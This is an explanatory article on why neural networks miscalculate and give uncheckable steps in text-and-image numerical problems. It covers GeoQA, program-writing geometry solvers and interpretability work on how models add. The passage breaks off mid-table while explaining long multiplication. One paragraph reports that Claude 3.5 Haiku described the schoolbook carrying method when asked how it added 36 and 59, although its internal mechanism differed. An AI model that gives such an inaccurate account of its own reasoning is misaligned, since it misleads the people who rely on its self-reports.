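# Why neural networks struggle with exact calculation and checkable solution steps in problems that combine text and images

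## What it takes to answer a numerical question about a picture

Multimodal numerical reasoning means answering a question that needs both a picture and a calculation. A pupil does this when working out an angle from a labelled triangle, and an analyst does it when computing a growth rate from a bar chart. Researchers have been trying to get neural networks to do it too. A neural network is software that passes an input through many layers of simple arithmetic, using settings learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. The networks discussed here are mostly vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

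Two common complaints about such systems are that they get the numbers wrong and that nobody can check their steps. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) made both complaints in a single sentence in *GeoQA*, a collection of school geometry problems. An example makes the two easier to tell apart.

### Reading, choosing and calculating

*Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses an example in which a system must add the values of two bars in a chart, 37 and 52. If the question were instead about the percentage increase from the first bar to the second, the system would have to read both values off the picture, choose the operations (subtract the first value from the second, then divide by the first), and calculate the answer: (52 − 37) / 37 = 15 / 37 ≈ 0.405, or 40.5%.

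Each step can fail while the other two succeed.

| What happens | Values read | Operations chosen | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything goes right | 37 and 52 | (52 − 37) / 37 | 40.5% |
| The system misreads a bar | 37 and 54 | (54 − 37) / 37 | 45.9% |
| It divides by the wrong bar | 37 and 52 | (52 − 37) / 52 | 28.8% |
| It slips in the division | 37 and 52 | (52 − 37) / 37 | 43.2% |

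A wrong answer alone often does not show which step failed. The 43.2% in the last row comes from a division error, but correct arithmetic would give the same figure if the system had read the second bar as 53.

All of these errors occur in practice, though not equally often. Even strong models misread pictures. *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction* (2026) tested models on turning charts back into data tables. Label errors were at most 1.4%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.1 still had value errors of 22.8%. Google's Gemini scored 95.2 out of 100 on grouped bars, whose tops are easy to line up with an axis, but 79.2 on area charts, where a reader has to infer values from overlapping filled regions.

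Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DataVista*, studied charts in videos and sorted 120 wrong answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro by cause. Perception errors made up 47.5% and reasoning errors 42.5%. Pure arithmetic accounted for 0.8%, or one answer. I would not conclude from this that arithmetic is solved, because many of the questions are about causes or how a video tells its story and need little calculation.

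*BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test built from business and academic images, sorts errors into five classes. Misread chart values have their own class, while wrong formulas and arithmetic slips share another. Grouping these two together obscures a useful distinction, because a calculator would fix the arithmetic slips but not the wrong formulas.

### How a vision-language model produces an answer

Most current vision-language models have the same three parts. The first, a network called a vision encoder, cuts the picture into small squares and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the square's contents. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) gives 16 by 16 pixels as a typical size, which divides a chart of 640 by 480 pixels into 1,200 squares. A small connecting network then converts the vectors into the format that the third part, a language model, uses for text.

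The language model can be far larger than the parts that process the image. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, connected a vision encoder of about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters that could not process images. They trained only the network connecting the two, which had about 50 million parameters.

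Language models process text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits. Each token also becomes a vector, so the language model receives the picture as more input alongside the question. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes this as a single stream of visual and text tokens, with the model generating only text.

The answer comes out one token at a time. A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's layers, and it ends with a probability for every token the model could produce next. The software picks one, appends it to the input and runs the network again. By the account in *DEX-AR* (2026), a picture of N tokens and a prompt of T tokens give the model N + T + t tokens to process at step t. For a picture x, a question q and an answer made of tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

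p(a₁ | x, q) × p(a₂ | x, q, a₁) × p(a₃ | x, q, a₁, a₂) × …

Suppose the model splits the answer for the two bars, "40.5%", into the tokens "40", ".", "5" and "%". To produce "40", the network must locate both bars against the axis, subtract, and divide precisely enough to tell 40 from 39 or 41, all in one forward pass, which is 78 layers in GLM-5.2. At that point, the input contains 37 and 52 only as patterns in the image vectors, not as text. The "5" after the decimal point requires even more precision, and the model has one more pass of the same depth to compute it.

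### Direct answers, written reasoning and programs

A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any steps first, so a reader who sees only "40.5%" can't check how the model got it. Even a correct number is weak evidence that the model used the chart. Lee and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions about pictures. It got 56.8% right with the pictures and 42.3% without them, while random guessing would get 12.2%.

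Written reasoning, or chain of thought, consists of steps that a model writes before its answer. For the two bars, it might write: "The first bar is 37 and the second is 52. The increase is 15. Dividing 15 by 37 gives 0.405, so the answer is 40.5%." This takes many more forward passes than answering at once. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, models trained to answer at once wrote about 7 or 8 tokens per question, while models trained to write out facts and calculations first wrote 43 to 59. Each number the model writes also becomes part of its input, so it can calculate the quotient from the written 15 and 37 without having to recover them from the image.

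A reader can check each sentence of a model's written reasoning against the picture and redo the arithmetic, but cannot see whether that reasoning produced the answer. The model still has the picture as input when it writes the answer, and nothing in the mechanism forces the answer to follow from the earlier steps. Researchers call a written solution faithful when it reflects what produced the answer.

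Direct answers and written reasoning both come from end-to-end models, which go from the problem to the answer with no separate calculator or solver. The alternative is for the model to write a program, a sequence of defined operations on named numbers that a computer can run:

```
first = 37
second = 52
increase = (second - first) / first * 100
```

The executor is the ordinary software that runs the program and returns the result, here 40.54. *Beyond NL2Code* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that write code about images, describes the model as mapping the picture and the question to a program, whose output is the answer.

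A reader can check more of this solution, because the values and operations are written in the code, anyone can rerun it, and the answer follows from the program by construction. But the reader still can't see where the values came from, because the line `second = 52` is itself the output of forward passes over an image. If the model writes 54 instead, the executor returns 45.9 without any warning. If it divides by `second`, the executor returns 28.8. Of the three failures in the table, the executor prevents only the arithmetic slip in the division.

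Zhao and colleagues also describe a separate use of code, in which a program crops or otherwise processes the image and the model then answers from the new version. Such a program helps the model read the image and may not calculate anything, so running code can improve accuracy for more than one reason.

### Wrong numbers and steps that cannot be checked

A system can solve one of these problems without solving the other. A model that answers "40.5%" directly could be right every time and still give no steps to check. The program containing 54 gives the wrong number, but anyone with the chart can find the error in seconds.

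A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. Suppose it misjudges the scale of the axis and reads the bars as 74 and 104. The increase is (104 − 74) / 74, which is again 40.5%. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a study of how models read gauges and other instruments, describes a similar case. Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the subdivisions on a measuring cylinder, made a later mistake that happened to offset the first, and arrived at the correct reading.

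Wang and colleagues counted how often models gave correct answers alongside wrong facts. They trained models to write down the values before answering and compared those values with the data behind each chart. Between 2.7% and 6.3% of the correct answers came with at least one wrong fact, and on a harder mixture of tasks the range was 6.9% to 18.2%. This is probably partly because some questions can be answered correctly despite a misreading. A model asked which of two bars is taller can be far off on both heights and still be right.

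How serious either complaint is depends on the model. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested are small, with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before any extra training, their direct answers were right on 58.0% to 66.6% of questions that asked for a comparison, a difference or a sum of two chart values. The strongest models of 2026 are much more capable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026.

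The setting can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on Chartography, a benchmark of 100 tasks on specialist charts such as wind roses and the survival curves used in medicine. The model scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% with them. The tools let it run code and crop the image, so the gain reflects better reading of the charts as well as any help with arithmetic, and the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed. A claim that neural networks cannot calculate is therefore hard to assess unless it specifies the model, date and setting.

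Researchers disagree about the remedy. Chen and colleagues argue that the network should write a program and leave the calculating to an executor. Others hold that a model that writes out its steps needs no calculator. A third view is that most errors arise between reading the picture and calculating, because the model can read the values and solve the problem correctly in separate tests but fails when it must do both at once. Wang and colleagues call this a composition failure.

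## The view that a program should do the calculating

In their 2021 GeoQA paper, Chen and colleagues argued against two kinds of system. The first used hand-written rules. GeoS, which Seo and colleagues built in 2015 for questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, turned text and diagrams into logical statements in hand-designed forms. Its dataset held only 185 problems, and there were too few forms to cover the variety of geometry questions. The second was the end-to-end network, which needs no hand-written rules but has to calculate internally.

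On this view, a neural network should write a program and ordinary software should run it. Networks are good at recognising patterns, for example that a right triangle with two known sides calls for Pythagoras' theorem. Ordinary software is good at squaring 13, subtracting 25 and taking the square root, and it gets the same result every time. The program also explains the solution. As Chen and colleagues put it, a reader of the program gets "a general understanding of the entire problem solving process".

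Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *Euclid-Omni*. They write that handing the steps to a solver ensures correctness and interpretability, while models that reason in ordinary language often invent intermediate steps. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 geometry problems generated by their software, and it solved 69.6%. When their solver supplied the solutions and Gemini only reworded them, every solution matched the correct answer. This is good evidence that the solver is exact, but the solver worked from the formal description behind each problem, so it never had to read a picture.

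### From coloured blocks to school geometry

The idea reached geometry from two simpler settings. One was CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids that Johnson and colleagues released in 2017, with questions such as how many red cubes there are. Each question comes with a program, which in this case picks out the red objects, keeps the cubes and counts them. Earlier systems had used one network to combine the picture and the question, but Yi and colleagues (2018) built a system that answered the questions through explicit steps like these. Chen and colleagues noted that CLEVR's operations were too simple for geometry, which needs several steps of calculation and some theorems.

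The other setting was word problems. In 2019 Amini and colleagues released MathQA, which pairs word problems with sequences of operations on the numbers in the text. Chen and colleagues borrowed its central idea, a domain-specific language (a small programming language made for one subject), and modelled one of their baselines on Amini and colleagues' work.

GeoQA contains 4,998 multiple-choice problems from Chinese school exams for grades 6 to 12, each with a text, a small diagram and four numerical options. Of these, 2,737 ask for an angle, 1,869 for a length, and 392 for something else, such as an area. More than ten trained college students used the published solutions to write a program for each problem, and one author checked every program.

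The programs draw on 18 operations:

| Type | Operations |
| --- | --- |
| Basic | equal, double, half |
| Arithmetic | add, subtract, multiply, divide |
| Trigonometric | sine, cosine, tangent, arcsine, arccosine |
| Theorems and formulas | Pythagoras for the hypotenuse, Pythagoras for a leg, proportion, circle area, circle perimeter, cone area |

There are also seven constants (30, 60, 90, 180, 360, π and 0.618, the golden ratio). An operation takes one to three inputs, which can be constants, numbers from the problem or results of earlier steps. Programs average about two steps and have at most four, because Chen and colleagues left out the few problems that needed more. The difficulty in GeoQA is therefore mostly in working out which two operations to use.

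### How the solver works

Chen and colleagues called their system the Neural Geometric Solver (NGS). It predates the vision-language models described earlier and is much smaller, but its division of labour is easy to see.

One network, the text encoder, reads the problem a word at a time and produces a vector for each word, while another, the diagram encoder, turns the picture into a grid of vectors. Chen and colleagues first trained the diagram encoder to put shuffled pieces of a diagram back in place and to name the shapes in it, then froze its settings. A third network combines the two sets of vectors, so that the question's wording can influence which parts of the diagram count. Chen and colleagues found the text more useful than the diagram, so they fed the text vectors in again before the next stage.

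The program decoder then writes the program one token at a time. Each token is an operation, a constant, or a label. The labels N0 and N1 stand for numbers in the problem, and V0 and V1 stand for results of earlier steps. As it writes, the decoder keeps several likely programs, a method called beam search. The number it keeps is the beam size, normally 10.

The last part, the executor, runs the candidate programs in order, most probable first. It rejects any program that breaks the grammar, for instance by giving an operation too few inputs, or whose result matches none of the four options. The first program to pass both checks gives the answer. If none passes, the executor reports "no result" instead of guessing.

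Here is an invented example. A right triangle has a hypotenuse of 13 and one leg of 5, the question asks for half the other leg, and the options are 5, 6, 8 and 12. A correct program is:

```
PythagoreanMinus  N0  N1
Half  V0
```

The executor substitutes 13 for N0 and 5 for N1. The first line gives √(13² − 5²) = √(169 − 25) = √144 = 12, which becomes V0. The second line halves it to 6, which matches an option.

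Suppose the decoder's most probable program starts with PythagoreanAdd, as if 13 and 5 were both legs. The result is √194 / 2 ≈ 6.96, which matches no option, so the executor drops the program and tries the next one. If the decoder instead stops after the first line of the correct program, the result is 12, which is an option, and the solver returns a wrong answer. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but checking the result against the options catches only the first mistake.

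### What the results show

Chen and colleagues tested their solver and several alternatives on 754 problems. They also gave the problems to ten students who had scored in the top 1% on China's university entrance exam, with two minutes per question.

| System | Input | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | none | 25.0 |
| Best classifier without programs (MCAN) | text and diagram | 39.5 |
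| Seq2Prog, which writes programs | text only | 54.2 |
| Seq2Prog | text and diagram | 53.4 |
| NGS | text and diagram | 57.4 |
| NGS with the practice tasks | text and diagram | 60.0 |
| Students | text only | 63.0 |
| Students | text and diagram | 92.3 |

The classifiers had to go straight from the problem to one of the answers. Chen and colleagues concluded that the gap between them and the program-writing systems proves that programs are important. The gap is large. With four options, a system that could solve 19% of the problems and guessed on the rest would score about 39.5%, so the best classifier had learned very little.

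But the two groups differ in other ways besides how the arithmetic is done. The program-writing networks trained on 3,499 annotated programs, which showed them which theorem applies to which problem, while the classifiers learned only from the right answers. The executor also uses the answer options and gets up to ten tries.

Results at different beam sizes help separate these effects. The wrong-answer figures and the last column below are calculated from the accuracy and no-result rates that Chen and colleagues report for the full solver.

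| Beam size | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No result (%) | Correct among problems answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 46.3 | 12.5 | 41.2 | 79 |
| 10 | 60.0 | 26.5 | 13.5 | 69 |
| 100 | 63.9 | 33.2 | 2.9 | 66 |

At beam size 1 the solver has no second program to try if the first matches no option, so 46.3% is the share of problems on which its only program gave exactly the right value. It's fairer to compare the classifier's score with this figure than with 60.0%. The solver still does clearly better, particularly as the classifier's score includes lucky guesses and the solver's includes almost none. Programs therefore have a real advantage, but two thirds of the headline gap (13.7 of 20.5 points) appeared only when the solver could try ten programs and discard those that matched no option.

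The added answers also become less reliable as the solver tries more candidate programs. If it keeps the answers it already had, going from 1 candidate to 10 adds answers on 27.7% of the problems, and about 49% of those are right. Going from 10 to 100 adds answers on another 10.6%, of which about 37% are right. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so many of the programs the executor accepts at that stage are wrong but happen to produce one of the answer choices.

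None of this shows how much exact arithmetic contributed, because Chen and colleagues didn't test a network trained to write the same steps and calculate the values itself.

The diagram helped the models surprisingly little. Giving it to Seq2Prog lowered the score from 54.2% to 53.4%, and a variant built on the language model BERT fell from 54.4% to 52.5%. The full solver beat the best text-only system by 5.6 points, but it also had a stronger design and no text-only version for comparison. The students, by contrast, gained 29.3 points from seeing the diagram. GeoQA's solver mostly turned text into programs, and a calculator could not fix its main weakness, which was its poor use of the diagram.

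### One theorem per step

Later work kept the executor but changed nearly everything else. *A Multi-Modal Neural Geometric Solver with Textual Clauses Parsed from Diagram* (Zhang, Yin and Liu, 2023) introduced a solver called PGPSNet and a dataset called PGPS9K. The dataset has 9,022 problems, over 90% of which can't be solved without the diagram.

Their programs have 34 operators. Most stand for a whole theorem or formula, such as the law of sines or the area of a kite, though a few simply add or multiply. Take one of their examples, which asks for the length of a chord BD. The line from the circle's centre A to a point E on the circle crosses the chord at right angles at C, with CA = 3 and EC = 2. The program is:

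```
Sum  N0  N1  V0
Gougu  N0  V1  V0
Multiple  V1  C2  V2
Get  V2
```

The first line adds 3 and 2 to get the radius, 5. Gougu is the Chinese name for Pythagoras' theorem, so the second line means 3² + V1² = 5². The unknown is in the middle of the equation, and the executor uses an algebra library to solve for it, giving V1 = 4. The third line multiplies that by C2, the constant 2, to get the chord, 8. The network only has to put the unknown in the right place, whereas in GeoQA's language it must choose between two versions of Pythagoras' theorem.

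PGPSNet also takes in the diagram differently, receiving the image along with short statements such as "line B C D", meaning that the three points lie on a line in that order, or "RW = 14". On Geometry3K, an older set of geometry problems, it got 65.0% right without seeing any answer options. NGS, which Zhang and colleagues retrained for the comparison, got 35.3%. Both systems had an exact executor, so that doesn't explain the gap of about 30 points. Much of the gain came from pre-training, in which the language part of the network learned to fill in missing words in the problems and diagram statements. Without pre-training, PGPSNet scored 38.4%.

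However, the statements about the diagram came from human annotations, which spared the network much of the reading. *Fuse, Reason and Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of these annotations with an improved version, PGPSNet-v2. The small model scored 68.2% with annotated statements and 65.2% with statements that another network had extracted from the picture. The three-point loss is modest, though these are clean textbook diagrams.

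Before accepting a program, PGPSNet-v2 also checks that every step has the right number of inputs, that the executor can calculate it, and that the values satisfy the theorem's conditions, such as a leg being shorter than the hypotenuse. On PGPS9K, this checking raised the small model from 59.7% to 63.4% and the large one from 67.1% to 69.4%. A program can pass these checks without matching the picture. In the triangle with sides 13 and 5, a program that treats both sides as legs passes and gives a hypotenuse of about 13.93. The system also can't draw extra lines in a diagram, which many harder problems require.

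The statements sometimes leave out details that change the answer. *LANS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows two diagrams that produce identical statements but have different answers, because an angle is acute in one and obtuse in the other. The paper's solver, also called LANS, therefore learns to match each point's name to its place in the image. This raised accuracy on Geometry3K from PGPSNet's 65.0% to 72.1%, with only 26 million parameters. The point positions used in training also came from annotations.

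### Solvers built on hand-written rules

The rule-based approach also continued. Inter-GPS, which Lu and colleagues released in 2021 together with Geometry3K, translates the text and diagram into formal statements and searches a library of theorems, rather than having a network write a program. It applies theorems whose conditions hold and adds their conclusions to the known facts until it finds the required quantity.

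Inter-GPS depends heavily on the translation. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it solved 44.6% of Geometry3K problems without answer options when it did the translation itself. It solved 64.2% with human-annotated diagrams and 69.0% when the text was annotated too. PGPSNet's 65.0% is comparable to the 64.2%, since both systems had help with the diagram. On that comparison, learning to write programs worked about as well as searching with rules. It is also far less work to extend to new problems.

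Rule-based solvers have since improved a great deal. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li and colleagues compare three of them on the 601 Geometry3K test problems, giving each solver formal descriptions of the problems. Inter-GPS solved 426, a 2025 system called PyEuclid solved 567, and their own, Euclidea, solved 595, or 99%. Euclidea alternates between applying geometric rules and solving the resulting equations. With the rules alone it solved 1 problem, and with the equations alone 36. So exact calculation solves few of these problems without a way to determine what to calculate.

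I take the 99% as the strongest result in favour of the program view and the clearest sign of its limits. Ordinary software can solve nearly any school geometry problem once it is in formal language. The remaining task is to translate the problem's picture and text into that language.

### Comparison with general models

For a few years, specialised solvers were well ahead of general models. In tests by Li and colleagues, the specialised solver LANS scored 72.1% on Geometry3K, while GPT-4V, then OpenAI's strongest model for images, scored 38.7%, although GPT-4V had to read the diagrams without annotations.

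Systems that leave the calculating to a program lost their lead on GeoQA first. *Enhancing the Geometric Problem-Solving Ability of Multimodal LLMs via Symbolic-Neural Integration* (Pan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general model, solved 64.2% of GeoQA problems without answer options, an executor or special training. That is more than NGS solved with the options. On Geometry3K, the same model was still about 20 points behind PGPSNet-v2.

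By 2026 that gap had closed too. *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares scores for both groups and adds a new solver, SD-GPS. The table shows Geometry3K scores without answer options, mostly from that comparison.

| System | Type | Correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | general model | 34.8 |
| NGS | writes programs | 35.3 |
| Inter-GPS | hand-written rules | 43.4 |
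| InternVL3-78B | general model | 57.4 |
| PGPSNet-v2 (small) | writes programs | 65.2 |
| LANS | writes programs | 72.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | general model | 82.9 |
| SD-GPS | network translates, rules solve | 86.4 |

Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beats every system from the GeoQA line, though Geometry3K has been public since 2021 and the model may have seen its problems in training. Results on other tests are broadly similar. In *GeoSym127K* (2026), which combines geometry problems from four benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 76.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 79.5% and the open model Qwen3.5-397B 87.5%. In *Concise Geometric Description as a Bridge* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81.8% on one set of plane geometry problems. The results in *Hilbert-Geo* (2026) are less favourable to general models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68% and 73%, against 80.2% for a solver that combines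 a network with formal rules and 87.9% for people. Newer models probably do better.

SD-GPS still has the highest score in the table, with a network of only 2 billion parameters that scores 36.6% when it answers by itself. The network translates the picture and text into formal statements, and a rule-based solver works out the answer from them. During training, the network earns a reward when the solver can use its translation to reach the right answer. Most of the improvement came from better translation. Teaching the network the formal language gave 74.9%, the rewards raised this to 79.5%, and letting the network repair failed translations raised it to 84.5%. Allowing it to suggest extra geometric facts, which the solver checks before using, added the last 1.9 points.

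General models are bad at this translation unless trained for it. When Li and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write the solver's formal language and let the solver find the answer, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 28.5%. The language is specialised and unfamiliar, so this result is weak evidence of how well such models do with ordinary code.

Researchers have also used exact solvers to write training material. Pan and colleagues used one to generate worked solutions, had a language model turn them into plain English, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the result together with an existing dataset. The model's multiple-choice score on GeoQA rose from 64.3% to 78.0%. They preferred this to training a network to write programs partly because they think programs are not naturally readable. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li and colleagues took a similar approach with only 20,000 examples, half of them from their own solver,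 and raised the same model's score on Geometry3K from 56.4% to 61.0%. The trained model works without a solver and does its own arithmetic, but it scores far below the solver, which solved 99% of those problems from their formal descriptions.

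## How a network calculates internally, and why long multiplication is hard to learn

Language models have no built-in calculator, but even small ones learn to add well while training to predict the next token of ordinary text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, where each answer had to be a single token. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, got 98.0% right. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two older models of similar size, got 80.5% and 77.2%.

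Multiplication and division are much harder for language models than addition. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, report how GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, did on 100 questions of each kind. It got every five-digit addition right, but only 5% of five-digit multiplications and 58% of two-digit divisions, which are close to what 15 / 37 requires. Newer models do better but still struggle with long multiplication. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without writing any steps, most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications, but even the strongest fail at five-digit ones.

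In 2021, Chen and colleagues accepted this weakness and left the arithmetic to an executor. Researchers have since studied how networks calculate internally, and their findings help explain why networks handle addition well but struggle with multiplication.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention copies information from one token's position to another, so the last token's position can collect both numbers in a sum. The other part is a large set of neurons. Each responds, more or less strongly, to some pattern in the vector at one position and adds a contribution to that vector. After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines which token comes next.

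### Two routes to 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers replaced them with 30 million trained features, many of which respond to something a person can describe. They then tracked which features activated which others as the model worked out the answer.

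To add 36 and 59, the model works out the rough size of the sum and its exact last digit in parallel. For the size, features for numbers of about the right magnitude lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, a feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

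The network gets the final 5 from something like a memorised addition table, in which 6 and 9 give 5, and it gets the tens digit from an estimate of the sum's size. The estimate can be off by up to four in either direction and the answer will still be right. This method avoids carrying, whereas a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes 5 and carries 1 to the tens column. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the pupil's method.

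Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether changing the features changed the answer. The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign, such as academic citations. To predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 and gets 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Such features can also supply an intermediate result. When the model completes (4 + 5) × 3 directly with 27, the features for 4 + 5 produce a 9 that later features use in the multiplication. So a single forward pass can handle a two-step calculation, at least when both steps are easy.

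These are selected cases. The researchers estimate that their method gives a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the stand-in model only approximates the real network.

### Numbers as positions on circles

The last digit of a number is its remainder when divided by 10. Networks can represent remainders compactly by placing numbers around circles, like the hours on a clock face. On a circle with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 all sit at the same point.

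Each number has a position on several circles at once. Goodfire, a company that studies how networks work internally, gives the example of 17 in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The number sits at 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10, and at 17 on the circle of period 100. A number n sits on the circle of period T at the angle 2πn/T, so its coordinates are cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T).

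Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, separately on each circle. For 6 + 8:

| Circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Period 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Period 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Period 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Period 100 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The only number below 100 that fits all four rows is 14. The last row alone would be enough if the network were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers on a circle of period 100 are only 3.6 degrees apart. On the circle of period 2, neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides, so a network that can't reliably tell 14 from 15 by size can still tell them apart because one is even. Goodfire suggests this as a likely reason for the small circles but calls the question open.

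Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models represent numbers on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and along a line on which numbers increase, which together form a helix. In GPT-J, attention in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the sum's position on the helix, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 turn that position into an output token. To check that the model uses the helix, they ran it on one sum and replaced its internal vector for the first number with the vector that the helix formula predicts for another number. The output moved towards the other number's answer almost as strongly as when they copied in the model's own vector for that number. But they couldn't isolate the step in which the neurons combine the two numbers' positions into one.

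*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months as a circle with a period of 12, where moving six places from August would give the same answer. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the model's internal state from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February.

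Most of this addition happens in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer. The model uses many of the same neurons for plain sums, months, weekdays and hours. When the researchers switched off all 28, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in the layer instead, it fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group works out the sum on its own circle. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

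Feucht and colleagues also found that the model could add correctly and then fail to turn the sum into a month. On month questions that it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, its internal state held the correct sum (30 in this case) in 63% of tests.

However, circles alone are not evidence of calculation. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every kind of language model they tested, in word vectors from the 2010s, and even in how often each number appears in ordinary text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal vectors, recovered remainders from the LSTM no better than chance. The stronger evidence that models calculate with circles comes from the experiments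 in which researchers switched off neurons or overwrote vectors and the answers changed.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models neither learn a general procedure for arithmetic nor memorise answers. They examined Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on all four basic operations. Their main case was Llama 3 8B, which they tested on numbers up to 1,000.

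When a model calculates 226 − 68, one neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and makes every answer in that range slightly more probable. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each neuron's effect is far too weak to pick out 158 alone, but many neurons raise its probability at once, making it the most probable answer. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

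About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers sorted 91% of the most important neurons into recognisable types of rule, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on questions that the rule covered, and by less on other questions. Questions the model got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than questions it got right, so missing rules did not explain the errors. But in total, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support when the model got the question wrong.

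This agrees with the circle account in important ways. In both accounts, a few neurons in the middle and later layers each narrow down the answer a little, and the model gives the number that fits best. A neuron for sums that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5 is a narrow rule and also marks a point on a circle. The feature for sums near 92 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a range rule, like the one for results between 150 and 180.

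Researchers disagree about how organised this process is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection in which the circles are only one ingredient, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation are not important for the other three. Feucht and colleagues describe something more like a component, with a group of neurons for each circle and the same groups used in several tasks. Part of the difference probably comes from what each team studied. Feucht's team looked at addition in one layer of one model, while Nikankin's looked at four operations across 16 layers. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results fit this explanation. Their helix described addition and subtraction well, but it did worse than a general statistical summary of the same size on integer division and multiplying by 1.5. They also allow that the method they identified may be one of several that a model uses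 at once.

Neither account includes a carry that moves from column to column, the step that lets the school method work for numbers of any length. Models' performance on long numbers is consistent with this. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on plain addition and told them to write just the answer. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini that could run code. At 20 digits, most already made a noticeable share of errors.

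### Long multiplication, column by column

Multiplication needs carries much sooner. Number the digits of the two factors from the right, starting at 0, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units digits. Every digit of one factor multiplies every digit of the other, and the partial product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, write the calculation for column k like this, with t for what they call the running sum:

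- column sum: sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k
- running sum: tₖ = sₖ + rₖ₋₁, where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right (0 for the first column)
- digit of the answer: cₖ = the remainder of tₖ on division by 10
- new carry: rₖ = tₖ / 10, rounded down

For 47 × 36, the digits are a₀ = 7, a₁ = 4, b₀ = 6 and b₁ = 3.

| Column | Partial products | Column sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | New carry |
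| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 × 6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
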